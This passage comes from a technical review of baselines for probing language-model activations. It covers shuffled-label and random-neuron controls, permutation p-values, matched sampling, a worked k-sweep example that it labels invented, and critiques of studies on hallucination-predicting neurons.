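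The correct baseline for such a probe is 0.2423, the accuracy of the best guess from position alone. The paper instead uses the uniform 1/11 as chance when it rescales accuracy so that chance becomes 0, so a probe that used only position would score about 0.17. This hardly matters for the paper's bracket probes, which are close to perfect by the second layer, but it could mislead when the real signal is weak.

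In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) used two restricted shuffles to measure the effect of position. They had two language models reason step by step through 25 tasks and saved the hidden state at every generated token. They inserted each saved state into a run in which the model had to answer directly. They trained a dense linear probe to predict from the saved state whether the model would then answer correctly.

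Earlier work by the same group found that states from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting only a state's position in the reasoning. In the first control, the researchers shuffled the true labels among states at the same position. This preserves the success rate at each position but removes any link between the labels and the particular question. In the second, they gave all states at a position the same random label, which tests how well a probe can read the position.

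| Model | True labels | Shuffled within each position | One random label per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.552 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.532 | 0.599 |

A free shuffle would have given an AUROC of about 0.5, so differences in success rate between positions account for roughly 0.03 to 0.05 of AUROC. The remaining gap of 0.26 to 0.28 must come from something that distinguishes states at the same position. These figures are averages over 25 tasks. In the weakest case, a task about judging causes, Qwen's probe scored 0.524 with the true labels, about 0.02 below its control with one random label per position.

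A similar restriction would help with the medical hallucination probes, because the four datasets differ so much in difficulty. Shuffling labels only within each dataset would preserve its hallucination rate. If the dataset can be reliably predicted from the units, the shuffled-label score for Meditron should then be close to 0.770, the AUROC of a rule that uses only the dataset. The selected units score 0.796, so their margin over the shuffled-label score would shrink from about 0.30 to about 0.03. For Llama, the shuffled-label score would be near 0.667, and the selected units would still beat it by almost 0.20.

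A free shuffle tests whether the activations carry any information about the labels, while a restricted shuffle tests whether they carry more than one could predict from the dataset, the position or the word.

### How far above chance is far enough?

Even when shuffled-label scores average 0.5, a score above 0.5 on the real labels is evidence of a signal only if it stands out from the spread of scores across individual shuffles. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (Zare, 2026) gives examples with very different spreads. The study applied dense probes to REVE and BIOT, two networks trained on recordings of electrical activity in the brain, and ran 100 shuffles for each result.

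| Task | Network | True labels | Shuffled labels (mean ± standard deviation) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure or no seizure | REVE | 0.793 | 0.502 ± 0.010 | 0.0099 |
| Alzheimer's or healthy | REVE | 0.860 | 0.507 ± 0.114 | 0.0099 |
| Alzheimer's or healthy | BIOT | 0.836 | 0.503 ± 0.073 | 0.0099 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia | BIOT | 0.687 | 0.498 ± 0.090 | 0.0198 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia | REVE | 0.670 | 0.517 ± 0.106 | 0.0990 |

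The AUROC of 0.670 in the last row is weak evidence that the probe beats chance, because it is only about 1.4 standard deviations above the shuffled mean. The comparison has 59 participants, and the probe takes 38,912 input values for each. In the seizure task, where shuffled scores vary much less, the same AUROC would have been overwhelming evidence.

The p-value comes from a simple count. If b of the m shuffles score at least as high as the true labels, then:

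p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

A shuffle could have produced the true labeling, so it counts as one more shuffle in both the numerator and the denominator of the p-value. Without this correction, p would be 0 whenever no shuffle reached the observed score, which no finite number of random shuffles can justify. *Refit the Probe* uses the same formula, which it credits to Phipson and Smyth, to compare one direction with 500 random ones.

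In the last row, p = 0.0990 means that nine of the 100 shuffles reached 0.670 or more, since (9 + 1)/(100 + 1) = 0.0990. The three values of 0.0099 are the lowest that 100 shuffles can give, and they show only that no shuffle scored as high as the true labels.

One hundred shuffles also give an imprecise p-value. Nine out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 16%, so more shuffles could conceivably have brought the last result below the usual threshold of 0.05. Running more requires only computing time. Mehrafarin and Konstas ran 100,000 to test whether probes transfer better between tasks of the same type, and none matched the observed difference, which gives a p-value of about 0.00001. Each of their shuffles only rearranged the task types, which is much faster than repeating the selection and refitting a probe every time.

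The spread of shuffled-label scores depends on how many labels can vary independently, which may be far fewer than the number of examples. BIOT's dementia comparison uses 11,267 four-second segments, but all segments from one participant have the same diagnosis. Zare therefore shuffled the diagnoses between participants, giving all of a participant's segments the same new label, and got a standard deviation of 0.090. If the segments had been independent and shuffled individually, the standard deviation would have been about 0.006, and the observed score of 0.687 would have seemed more than 30 standard deviations above chance.

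The seizure task needed a different shuffle because each of its 23 patients has segments both with and without a seizure. Zare therefore shuffled the labels within each patient. The same choice arises in language models when many tokens come from one text. If the label applies to the whole text, all its tokens should share one label in each shuffle.

Testing many properties makes a lucky result more likely. Among 100 properties with no signal at all, about five will have p-values of 0.05 or lower. A strict correction for 100 tests requires a p-value of at most 0.0005, which takes at least 1,999 shuffles to reach. *Refit the Probe* used a slightly less strict version, the Holm procedure, for its eight main comparisons.

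In a large dataset, by contrast, almost any real association passes the test. With Meditron's 20,912 answers, the standard deviation of a single uninformative unit's AUROC is about 0.004, so even an AUROC of 0.51 would usually be significant. The 500 random units, which score 0.789, would pass as easily as the selected ones.

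## How should the baselines be run so that the comparison is fair?

A fair random-unit baseline uses the same pool, the same search for a penalty and the same held-out examples as the selected units, and omits only the ranking. A fair shuffled-label baseline repeats every step that uses the labels. These details matter because lifts are often tiny. In the medical hallucination study they were 0.002 to 0.007, and several common shortcuts can shift a score by that much.

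### The procedure

1. Choose the pool of units, the metric, the values of k and the number of random draws, R, before looking at any held-out score. A reasonable start is k = 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024, with R = 199.
2. Split the examples into five folds, keeping related examples together, such as paraphrases of one fact or tokens from one text. Each fold is the test set once, and the other four are then the training set.
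3. Using only the training set, drop units whose activation never changes, compute each remaining unit's mean and standard deviation for scaling, and rank the units with the selection rule.
4. Take the top k units. Pick the penalty from a fixed grid by cross-validation inside the training set, ranking the units again in each inner split. Refit the probe on the whole training set and score it on the test fold. The average over the five folds is Sel(k).
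5. Draw R random sets of k units from the same pool. Give each set the same scaling, penalty search and refit, and score it on the same test folds. Use the same random set in all five folds. The mean of the R scores is Units(k).
6. Shuffle the labels, rerun steps 3 and 4, and repeat this at least 199 times. Restrict the shuffle if the dataset or the position could predict the label.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for every k.
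8. For each k, report Sel(k), Units(k), the lift and the shuffled scores. Also report b, the number of random sets that score at least as high as the selected one. The selected set then ranks b + 1 out of R + 1.

You can add the random-direction baseline by multiplying the activations by a random d × d orthogonal matrix and running steps 3 and 4 on the new axes.

With six penalties and five inner splits, each random set needs 31 fits per outer fold, so the random draws take about 185,000 fits over six values of k. Tuning the penalty on ten random sets for each k and reusing the typical value for the rest requires fewer fits. Reusing the penalty tuned for the selected units would be unfair.

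### Where should the random units come from?

Drawing random units from the whole network tests both which layers the ranking chose and which units it chose within them, while a layer-matched draw tests only the choice of units within layers. If 12 of the top 16 units are in layer 20, three are in layer 21 and one is in layer 5, a layer-matched draw takes 12 random units from layer 20, three from layer 21 and one from layer 5.

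Layer matching can make the baseline harder to beat if the ranking picked better layers, or easier to beat if it concentrated on layers where neurons overlap, because the matched draws come from the same layers. Derogar Odolou and colleagues used both matched and unmatched draws, but on different datasets and at different k, so we can't tell from their results how much difference the matching made.

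The pool for random draws should normally include the selected units, so that the selected set is a possible draw. The overlap between the selected set and a random one is then small in wide layers but larger in narrow ones. Two random sets of 500 units from 11,008 share about 23 on average. In BERT's layers of 768, Antverg and Belinkov calculate that two random sets of 100 share about 13, and sets of 150 would share about 29. The lift must shrink as k approaches d, because both probes end up using the same units.

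Dead units, which never activate, lower the random baseline because a constant column adds nothing to a linear probe. If half the pool is dead, a draw of 16 units contains only about eight live ones. In the earlier toy layer with δ = 0.3 and ρ = 0.05, this would cut the random AUROC from 0.74 to 0.70. At k = 500, the drop would be less than 0.01. Dead units therefore inflate the lift mostly at small k, which is also where researchers tend to find a lift.

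### Matching variance and firing rate

Some selection rules tend to pick units with a wide range or a high firing rate. Drawing the random units to match the selected ones on these properties tests whether the selected units are better than others that are equally active.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses a sampling method that is easy to adapt to probes, although the researchers applied it to individual weights that they set to zero. They sorted the weights of each matrix into ten equal-sized bins by magnitude, counted how many of their 1,000 targeted weights fell into each bin, and drew the same number of other weights from that bin. For a probe, the bins would hold units of one layer, sorted by standard deviation.

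Baseline neurons should be matched on the standard deviation within classes, because total variance also includes the difference between the classes, which is the signal itself. For Meditron's best neuron, which has an effect size of 1.28, that difference makes up about 29% of the total variance. Matching on total variance would therefore pair this neuron with noisier ones.

Closer matching leaves fewer pairs to compare. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) compared two groups of autoencoder features, pairing each feature in one group with the unpaired feature in the other that was closest in firing-frequency rank. Allowing a difference of up to 20 percentile points kept 86% of the pairs and reduced the standardised difference in firing frequency from 0.715 to 0.165. A five-point limit reduced it to 0.034 but kept only 55% of the pairs. The same loss would reduce a 20-unit probe to about 11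 units, so the comparison would no longer test the original probe.

The accuracy gap between the two groups remained after matching: it was 1.6 points before and between 2.0 and 2.5 points after, though the confidence intervals overlap.

Matching the baselines on one property can also make them unequal on another. About half of random directions are positive on any given token, far more than in a trained autoencoder. Shen therefore kept only the 24 strongest activations per token for both the autoencoder and the random directions, and the strongest two for the hidden-state entries. This made the active fractions similar, but it helped leave too few usable hidden-state entries for a fair comparison.

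### Tuning the penalty and choosing the layer

Using the same fixed penalty for the probe and its baseline can favour one of them, especially without scaling, because units with a small range need large weights, which are penalised more. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan choose among six penalty strengths by five-fold cross-validation and repeat the scaling and feature selection in each fold. The penalty needs to be chosen separately for random sets because the best value depends on how strong and how correlated the units are.

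Choosing a layer by its test score can also bias that score upward. Vankadaru and colleagues chose each model's best layer using the same cross-validated scores they report. The standard deviation of those scores, estimated by bootstrap, is about 0.003. If all 32 layers were equally good and their errors independent, the best score would be about 0.006 too high. The actual bias is probably smaller, because every layer's probe classifies the same answers.

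Much of this bias would cancel in the lift if the selected and random units gained equally from the choice of layer. But the scan's top scores are identical to the selected units' scores, which suggests that the researchers picked the layer where the selected units happened to do best. Random units would then gain less from that choice.

One remedy is to choose the layer in the inner folds of a nested cross-validation. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) chose several layers for a hallucination probe by ordinary cross-validation, then used a nested version to check the optimistic bias and found it was at most 0.010. The paper calls this negligible, which is fair for an AUROC far above chance but not for a lift of 0.005.

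In one comparison, Derogar Odolou and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing the layer on CounterFact and testing on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. For the residual stream, they chose layer 25 in Mistral, 21 in Qwen and 31 in Llama. The choice made almost no difference on TriviaQA, where a small neural network using those layers scored within 0.003 of one using the last layer.

### Why bottom-ranked units are a weak control

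Researchers sometimes test a ranking by comparing its top neurons with its bottom ones, a test almost any ranking can pass. Derogar Odolou and colleagues included two such controls along with their uniform random draws. One used the lowest-scoring neurons. The other used neurons from the lower half by score but the upper half by variance, in case the lowest-scoring neurons did badly only because they barely varied.

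| Model | Bottom-ranked | High variance, low score | Selected minus bottom | Selected minus high-variance | Selected minus uniform random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.507 | 0.600 | +0.318 | +0.225 | −0.004 |
| Qwen | 0.515 | 0.577 | +0.223 | +0.161 | −0.015 |
| Llama | 0.520 | 0.568 | +0.233 | +0.185 | −0.015 |

Against the two low-scoring controls, selection seems to work extremely well. Against uniform random neurons it has no benefit at all.

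The bottom-ranked neurons score near chance because the ranking looks for exactly the neurons that can't help. For Gaussian classes with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best linear probe has a squared effect size of:

d′² = μᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ

where μ is the vector of differences between class means. Because the ranking uses the gap between class means, its lowest neurons are those whose entries in μ are closest to zero. Their d′ is therefore close to zero too, unless they also have very little noise. Even then, the unscaled inputs and the fixed penalty would make it hard for the probe to use them.

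The high-variance control only partly fixes this. It chooses neurons with a small difference between class means and a large variance, both of which lower the effect size. These neurons should therefore perform worse than typical ones, so their scores of 0.57 to 0.60 do not show how well a typical neuron performs.

A bottom-ranked control can still detect a broken ranking. If the probe scored as well on the bottom-ranked units as on the top-ranked ones, the ranking would be of no use to it.

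### Separating the ranking from the probe

A high score can come from a good ranking of neurons or from a good classifier. Antverg and Belinkov separated the two by testing every ranking with every classifier. They ranked the neurons of multilingual BERT by the weights of a linear probe, by a greedy search with a Gaussian probe, and by the difference between class means. They also reversed each ranking and added a random one. The seven rankings and two classifiers gave 14 curves, each covering up to 150 neurons, for every combination of language, attribute and layer.

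In almost half of the combinations, every ranking beat the random order and the random order beat every reversed ranking, regardless of the classifier. In the rest, the choice of classifier could matter more than the ranking. The Gaussian classifier sometimes did better on neurons from a reversed ranking than the linear classifier did on its own top neurons, but it sometimes scored lower than always guessing the same label would.

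With the classifier held fixed, the results were much more consistent. Top-ranked neurons beat random ones, and random neurons did significantly better than bottom-ranked ones. This held even for ranking by class means, which usually did worse than the other two methods, so a ranking isn't necessarily good just because its top-ranked neurons beat its bottom-ranked ones.

With small sets of neurons, the linear classifier did better using the Gaussian method's ranking than its own, but its own ranking worked better for larger sets. The Gaussian classifier's high scores came partly from memorising words, as its lower selectivity on control tasks indicates.

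Repeating the comparison with a second classifier, used for both the selected and the random units, shows whether the lift depends on the choice of classifier.

### Twenty selected features against twenty random ones

Delisle and Tan used a simpler design. They trained autoencoders on eight language models and used the features to classify the sentiment of film and product reviews, the topic of news stories and the emotion in short messages. For each task, they selected the 20 features whose firing had the highest mutual information with the label in the training data. As a baseline, they used 20 random active features and averaged the scores over only five draws. They did not report random scores for other values of k.

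The next table gives test accuracy in percent for their standard autoencoders, averaged over the four tasks.

| Model | 20 selected | 20 random | Lift | Full hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 75.1 | 47.8 | 27.4 | 80.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 73.7 | 48.0 | 25.6 | 79.2 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 78.8 | 46.8 | 32.0 | 83.9 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 79.0 | 45.7 | 33.3 | 86.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 78.9 | 46.7 | 32.3 | 86.2 |
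| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.4 | 45.5 | 33.9 | 86.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 80.5 | 48.3 | 32.3 | 86.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 79.8 | 47.1 | 32.7 | 86.4 |

Two of the tasks have two classes, one has four and one has six, so average chance accuracy is roughly 35% to 39%. Twenty random features score only about ten points above chance, which is worse than the single best feature, at 56% to 63%.

The lift is so large partly because autoencoder features are rarely active. Only 64 of the 3,072 to 16,384 features can fire on any one token. The study excludes features that fire on fewer than about one token in a thousand. But a feature just above that limit would still be zero in about 94% of 64-token texts, if its firings were independent. A random neuron in a feed-forward layer, by contrast, usually has a nonzero value on every input.

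Delisle and Tan did not match the random features by firing rate. Selecting features by mutual information favours those that fire often enough to be useful, so some of the lift may come from avoiding very rare features. Drawing random features with matched firing rates would show how much, though it would probably not remove the whole lift of 26 to 34 points.

Five draws are enough to estimate an average when the lift is this large, but too few to show where the selected set falls in the distribution, because even a set that beats all five has a p-value of 1/6.

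### The mean, the 95th percentile or the best draw?

Comparing the selected set with the mean of the random draws tests whether selection helps on average. The lift is calculated from this mean and is the right measure of how much selection helps. When many draws score almost the same, a set can rank near the top even if it beats the mean by a trivial amount.

Comparing the selected set's score with the 95th percentile of the random sets' scores shows whether the selected set is unusual. If its score is higher, fewer than about one in 20 random sets perform as well. Vankadaru and colleagues plot the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile around the random mean, so readers can judge both the average and the spread.

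Delisle and Tan compare a single direction, the first principal component, with the 95th percentile of random directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, this component explains 32% of the variance in surprisal, a measure of how unexpected the next token is, and the 95th percentile of 32 random directions is also 32%. Across eight models and five quantities, the component beats that percentile in only two of 40 cases.

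The baseline depends heavily on the pool from which the random directions are drawn. In the same test, requiring them to be orthogonal to the first component lowers their 95th percentile for surprisal in Llama from 32% to under 1%. Unrestricted random directions do well mainly because they pick up some of that component.

Beating the best draw is the strictest of these tests, but its difficulty depends on the number of draws. If the scores are roughly normal, the best of 20 draws is on average 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above it. A claim to have beaten every draw should therefore state the number of draws. For example, *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026), which measures how specialised neurons are, found that none of 5,000 random reorientations of a network's weights matched the trained network, so the p-value is 1/5,001, or about 0.0002.

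The random set that scores best on the test data also benefits from luck on that data. To find out whether a random search that takes little compute could replace the ranking, a researcher should pick the random set with the best inner cross-validation score and test only that set.

The selected neurons may beat every random draw without being unique. If another set of 16 neurons were just as good, a few thousand random draws would almost certainly miss it. A more direct test is to remove the selected neurons from the pool, run the selection again and see how far the score falls.

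### Spread across draws and finite test data

A random baseline's score is uncertain for at least two reasons. It depends on which units are drawn and on which examples are in the finite test set. More draws make the random mean more precise, but they don't reduce the uncertainty from the test set, because every draw is scored on the same examples.

In the CounterFact comparison, the standard deviation across 50 random draws for Qwen was 0.005, so the standard error of the random mean is about 0.005/√50, or 0.0007. On TriviaQA, resampling the 10,000 test questions gives the linear probe's score a standard deviation of 0.004 to 0.005, which drawing more random sets does not reduce.

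The spread can also look too small if each score averages several random sets. Derogar Odolou and colleagues describe their uniform draws as specific to each fold, which suggests that every score averages three different sets. The spread for a single set could then be up to √3 times as large, which would put the selected neurons about one to three standard deviations below the random mean instead of two to five. Step 5 avoids this by keeping each random set fixed across folds.

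A paired bootstrap gives a confidence interval for the lift. The researcher resamples the test examples, recomputes the selected score and the random mean on the same resample, and takes the difference. If both scores have a standard deviation of 0.004 and a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of the lift is 0.0025. Treating them as independent would give 0.0057, which could make a real lift look like noise. Neither figure includes the variation from training on different data. Measuring that requires repeating the whole procedure on new splits.

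### A worked example

The numbers in this k-sweep are invented. The layer has 10,000 units, and the dataset has 10,000 answers, half of them hallucinated. The selection rule is difference in means, and there are 199 random sets and 199 label shuffles at each k.

| k | Selected | Random mean | Random 95th percentile | Best random set | Lift (95% interval) | Random sets at or above selected | Highest shuffle |
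|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.550 | 0.640 | 0.710 | 0.150 (0.137 to 0.163) | 1 | 0.516 |
| 4 | 0.750 | 0.620 | 0.678 | 0.716 | 0.130 (0.118 to 0.142) | 0 | 0.518 |
| 16 | 0.790 | 0.710 | 0.743 | 0.765 | 0.080 (0.070 to 0.090) | 0 | 0.515 |
| 64 | 0.815 | 0.785 | 0.801 | 0.812 | 0.030 (0.022 to 0.038) | 0 | 0.517 |
| 256 | 0.820 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.828 | 0.003 (−0.003 to 0.009) | 45 | 0.519 |
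| 1,024 | 0.811 | 0.818 | 0.823 | 0.826 | −0.007 (−0.012 to −0.002) | 197 | 0.516 |
| 10,000 | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0 | 199 | 0.516 |

No shuffled-label score comes close to the selected units' score at any k, so the layer clearly carries information about hallucination. The random units also carry this information.

At k = 1, the selected unit is far better than a typical one, but one of the 199 random units beats it. This suggests that around 50 units in the layer may be better than the selected one, although the sample is compatible with anything from one to almost 300. Selecting units by difference in means can miss these better units if they have a narrow range. The researcher could count them by scoring all 10,000 units one at a time.

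At k = 4, the selected set beats every random set, which gives a p-value of 1/200. The lift is also large, so this row is good evidence that the ranking finds unusually informative units.

The rank is the same at k = 16, but the lift has fallen from 0.130 to 0.080, so reporting only the rank would hide the decline.

At k = 64, the selected set still beats all 199 random sets, but it is only 0.003 above the best of them. A few thousand more draws would probably produce some random sets that match the selected one. Selection does help, by about 0.03.

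The selected score is highest at k = 256, so a paper that reported only the best score would use this row, where selection no longer helps much. The interval for the lift includes zero, and 45 random sets score at least as high, which gives a p-value of 46/200, or 0.23.

With 1,024 units, the selected set does worse than nearly all the random sets. The interval excludes zero, so noise in the test data probably doesn't explain the gap. Overlap between the top-ranked units is a more likely explanation.

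In the last row, the selected and random sets both contain the whole layer, so the lift has to be zero. The 256 selected units beat the full layer by 0.030, but 256 random units beat it by 0.027.

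## What does a headline accuracy show once the baselines are known?

A high held-out accuracy usually shows that a network carries information about the label. It leaves open whether other neurons carry the same information and whether the network uses the neurons in the probe. *H-Neurons* is a good test case because Gao and colleagues report scores for both selected and random neurons, and other researchers have since repeated parts of the work. The selected neurons predict hallucination much better than the same number of random ones. But rerunning the selection gives a partly different set, and changing the activations of neurons selected this way has shifted factual accuracy by less than three percentage points.

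### Four claims behind one number

Suppose a probe on 20 neurons predicts hallucination with an accuracy of 80%. Readers might take this as support for any of four claims.

| Claim | Main comparison | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | Shuffled labels | Shuffled labels score about as high |
| A few units suffice | The full layer, and larger values of k | The score keeps climbing as k grows |
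| These particular units are special | Random units at the same k | Random units score about as high |
| The network uses these units | Changing their activations, with random units as a control | Changing random units has the same effect |

The easiest claim to support is that the model's activations contain information that predicts the property, but that information may be only indirectly related to the property. If a model makes most of its mistakes on questions about obscure people, a probe that detects obscure names will predict hallucination. Shuffling the labels across all questions also breaks the link between obscurity and hallucination, so this baseline can't show which of the two the probe detects.

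The random-unit baseline also matters for the claim that a few units suffice. If 20 random neurons reach 78%, 20 neurons are enough, but almost any 20 would do. The random-direction baseline tests whether the neuron basis has a special role. It has none if the best 20 directions of a rotated layer also reach 80%.

Calling the selected neurons "special" can mean that they predict better than typical neurons, which the random-unit baseline tests directly. It can also mean that no other small set would predict as well, which even a large lift over that baseline doesn't establish.

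None of the three baselines can show whether the network uses the neurons. Testing that requires changing the activations and observing what the network does.

### H-Neurons compared with random neurons

Gao and colleagues sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question and kept 1,000 questions that a model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered incorrectly. GPT-4o then marked the tokens that contained the answer. For each neuron, the researchers measured the size of the vector it adds to its block's output, relative to the size of the whole output. They averaged this contribution over the answer tokens and, separately, over all other tokens.

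The researchers trained an L1 probe to pick out the answer tokens of wrong answers. Its negative examples were the answer tokens of correct answers and the other tokens of both kinds of answer. The researchers then trained a second probe on the same number of random neurons.

Gao and colleagues tested the probes on new TriviaQA questions and three other sets: NQ-Open (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedicine) and NonExist (questions about invented things, such as a made-up medicine). Their paper describes balanced test sets for NQ-Open and BioASQ, and their code repository describes balanced sampling for TriviaQA, so chance accuracy on these three is 50%. They do not state the balance of NonExist.

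In the next table, the first four columns of numbers are for TriviaQA. All numbers are percentages or percentage points.

| Model | Selected | Random | Random above chance | Lift | Lift, NQ-Open | Lift, BioASQ | Lift, NonExist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78.4 | 61.7 | 11.7 | 16.7 | 15.4 | 16.1 | 10.2 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 81.0 | 61.1 | 11.1 | 19.9 | 14.5 | 16.7 | 29.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9 | 62.0 | 12.0 | 14.9 | 11.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
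| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 | 65.2 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 10.1 | 10.2 | 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 | 56.1 | 6.1 | 14.0 | 10.3 | 13.1 | −7.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 | 68.4 | 18.4 | 14.3 | 8.3 | 7.4 | 27.1 |

For Gemma-3-27B, the headline accuracy of 83.6% consists of 50 points of chance, 15.2 points that random neurons also get, and a lift of 18.4 points. Random neurons thus account for almost half of the accuracy above chance, but this share can overstate how much information they carry. If the scores in each class were Gaussian with equal spread and the probe used the best threshold, 83.6% would correspond to an effect size of 1.96, and the random neurons' 65.2% to 0.78. The squared effect size for the random neurons would then be only about a sixth as large.

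The paper does not report how many random sets it drew or how much their scores varied. This matters most for Llama-3.1-8B, whose probe uses about nine neurons, because scores for such small sets can vary a lot. Still, the selected neurons score higher than the random ones on TriviaQA in all six models. If selection had no benefit, that would happen by chance about 1 time in 64, even with a single draw per model.

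The claim that these neurons are better than typical ones is well supported for ordinary factual questions. The claim that a few neurons are enough is also fairly well supported, because a dense probe typically adds only one to three points of accuracy, according to Gao and colleagues' repository.

The best-known figure, "less than 0.1%" of neurons, is less informative, because equally small random sets also predict hallucination better than chance. It also obscures how widely k, the number of neurons used, varies between models. The probe uses about nine neurons in Llama-3.1-8B but roughly 240 of about 1.3 million in Gemma-3-27B.

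#### Invented entities

The NonExist scores are harder to interpret. On Mistral-7B, the selected neurons score 91.1% and the random ones 80.9%. The 10.2-point lift is valid for any class balance, but if about 80% of the responses in that test set were hallucinated, always predicting "hallucinated" would score almost as well as the random neurons.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the selected neurons score 43.1% and the random ones 50.6%. This contradicts the paper's statement that the selected neurons outperform random ones across all models and settings. If the test set is balanced, the selected neurons are also worse than guessing.

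#### Does the threshold exaggerate the lift?

Accuracy depends on the probe's threshold, which may be wrong for the test set because only a quarter of the training examples are positive, compared with half of the test examples. Unless the researchers weighted the classes equally, the probe will flag too few answers. This lowers a weak probe's accuracy more than a strong one's, because the weak probe's scores for the two classes overlap more.

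A simple calculation gives an idea of the size of the effect. Assume that all negative examples have the same Gaussian distribution and that the probe learns the ideal threshold for its training set. With a share of positives of one quarter, that threshold is ln 3/d′ above the midpoint between the classes, so accuracy on a balanced test set is:

½ × [Φ(d′/2 − ln 3/d′) + Φ(d′/2 + ln 3/d′)]

An effect size of 1 gives an accuracy of 61% and an effect size of 2 gives 81%, which almost exactly match the random and selected scores of Mistral-Small-24B. With the threshold at the midpoint instead, the same probes would score 69% and 84%, and the lift would fall from 20 points to 15. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so reporting it for both sets would show how much better the selected set separates the classes.

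### Would another run choose the same neurons?

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues repeated the selection on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. They trained separate probes on TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open, choosing from 348,160 neurons.

| Model | Dataset | Neurons selected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | TriviaQA | 9 | 0.811 |
| Gemma 3 4B | BioASQ | 8 | 0.974 |
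| Gemma 3 4B | NQ-Open | 4 | 0.628 |
| MedGemma 4B | TriviaQA | 4 | 0.735 |
| MedGemma 4B | BioASQ | 7 | 0.955 |
| MedGemma 4B | NQ-Open | 2 | 0.612 |

A few neurons can again predict hallucination, though only weakly on NQ-Open. Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as incorrect answers, so their hallucinated class may include responses such as "I don't know", which are probably easier to detect than false answers.

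The replication's claim to exceed the original results on two datasets rests on comparing two different measures. It subtracts 0.5 from its AUROC on TriviaQA to get a "gap" of 0.311, and compares this with an original gap of 0.149, which is the lift in accuracy over random neurons that Gao and colleagues found for Gemma-3-4B. A closer comparison uses the replication's balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracies on the two classes. The probe trained on TriviaQA reaches 71% on TriviaQA, 78% on BioASQ and 65% on NQ-Open, compared with 77%, 71% and 71% in the original. These results replicate detection reasonably well, but they can't confirm the lift because the replication has no random-neuron probe.

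Cavus and colleagues then tested whether the selected neurons are unique, using a separate run for TriviaQA that selected ten neurons instead of nine.

| Dataset | Neurons with a close correlate | Overlap between resampled runs | Shared with the L2 ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 7 of 10 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ | 8 of 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open | 4 of 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 have a close correlate, meaning an unselected neuron whose correlation with the selected one is above 0.7 in either direction. Two neurons that both predict hallucination will correlate somewhat because of the label alone, but with balanced classes each would need an effect size of about 3.1 for the label to produce a correlation of 0.7. Most of these pairs therefore probably share more than the label. Most of the selected neurons thus have possible substitutes, but it is unclear whether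 this is unusual, because the study does not report the figure for random neurons.

The overlap is measured by the Jaccard index, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. A value of 0.47 means that two runs on resampled training data share about six of ten neurons. Two random sets of ten would almost never share even one, so the selection picks up a real signal, but a list of ten neurons from a single run looks more precise than it is.

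The last column compares the selected neurons with the same number of top-ranked neurons from a probe with an L2 penalty. An L2 penalty spreads weight across correlated neurons, so we would expect low agreement if many neurons carried overlapping information.

Neuron selection can be more stable for other properties. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) trained sparse probes to distinguish human from machine-written text and found overlaps of 0.67 to 0.76 between folds. Probes on the 45 to 62 most stable neurons reached accuracies of 86.5% to 97.2%. But cross-validation folds usually share most of their training data, which may explain part of this stability.

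Even within one model, the best neurons can depend on which token the probe reads. In their medical study, Vankadaru and colleagues compared the top 50 neurons at two token positions and found at most about three in common. But the activations of the top 500 arranged the answers very similarly at the two positions, with a similarity score of 0.86 to 0.95 out of 1. The researchers conclude that different neurons express the same pattern at different positions. This is plausible, but the dominant direction in each of these layers could produce a high similarity on its own. Computing the same score for 500 random neurons would show how much the selection adds.

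### Do the neurons predict hallucination in other subjects?

If a probe has found a general hallucination signal, it should work on questions unlike those it was trained on. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested this on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters across six domains: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code. They trained an L1 probe on each domain and tested each probe on all six.

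The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain but only 0.563 across domains. Transfer between law and science was better, at about 0.70 to 0.72. Some transferred probes scored far below chance, such as one in Nemotron-4B that scored 0.210 when trained on code and tested on moral judgement.

Vaddi and Vaddi's test doesn't establish their conclusion that each domain has its own hallucination neurons, because it transfers the probe's weights along with its neurons. The same neurons could be useful in a new domain but need different weights. Derogar Odolou and colleagues transferred only the choice of neurons and trained new weights, and their selected neurons still beat layer-matched random ones on TriviaQA. Repeating that test between law, finance and code would show whether these domains need different neurons or only different weights.

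The selected set of neurons also varies within a domain. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained the same probe with different random seeds, the selected sets overlapped by 0.467 on average. Any difference between the neuron sets of two domains has to be judged against that figure.

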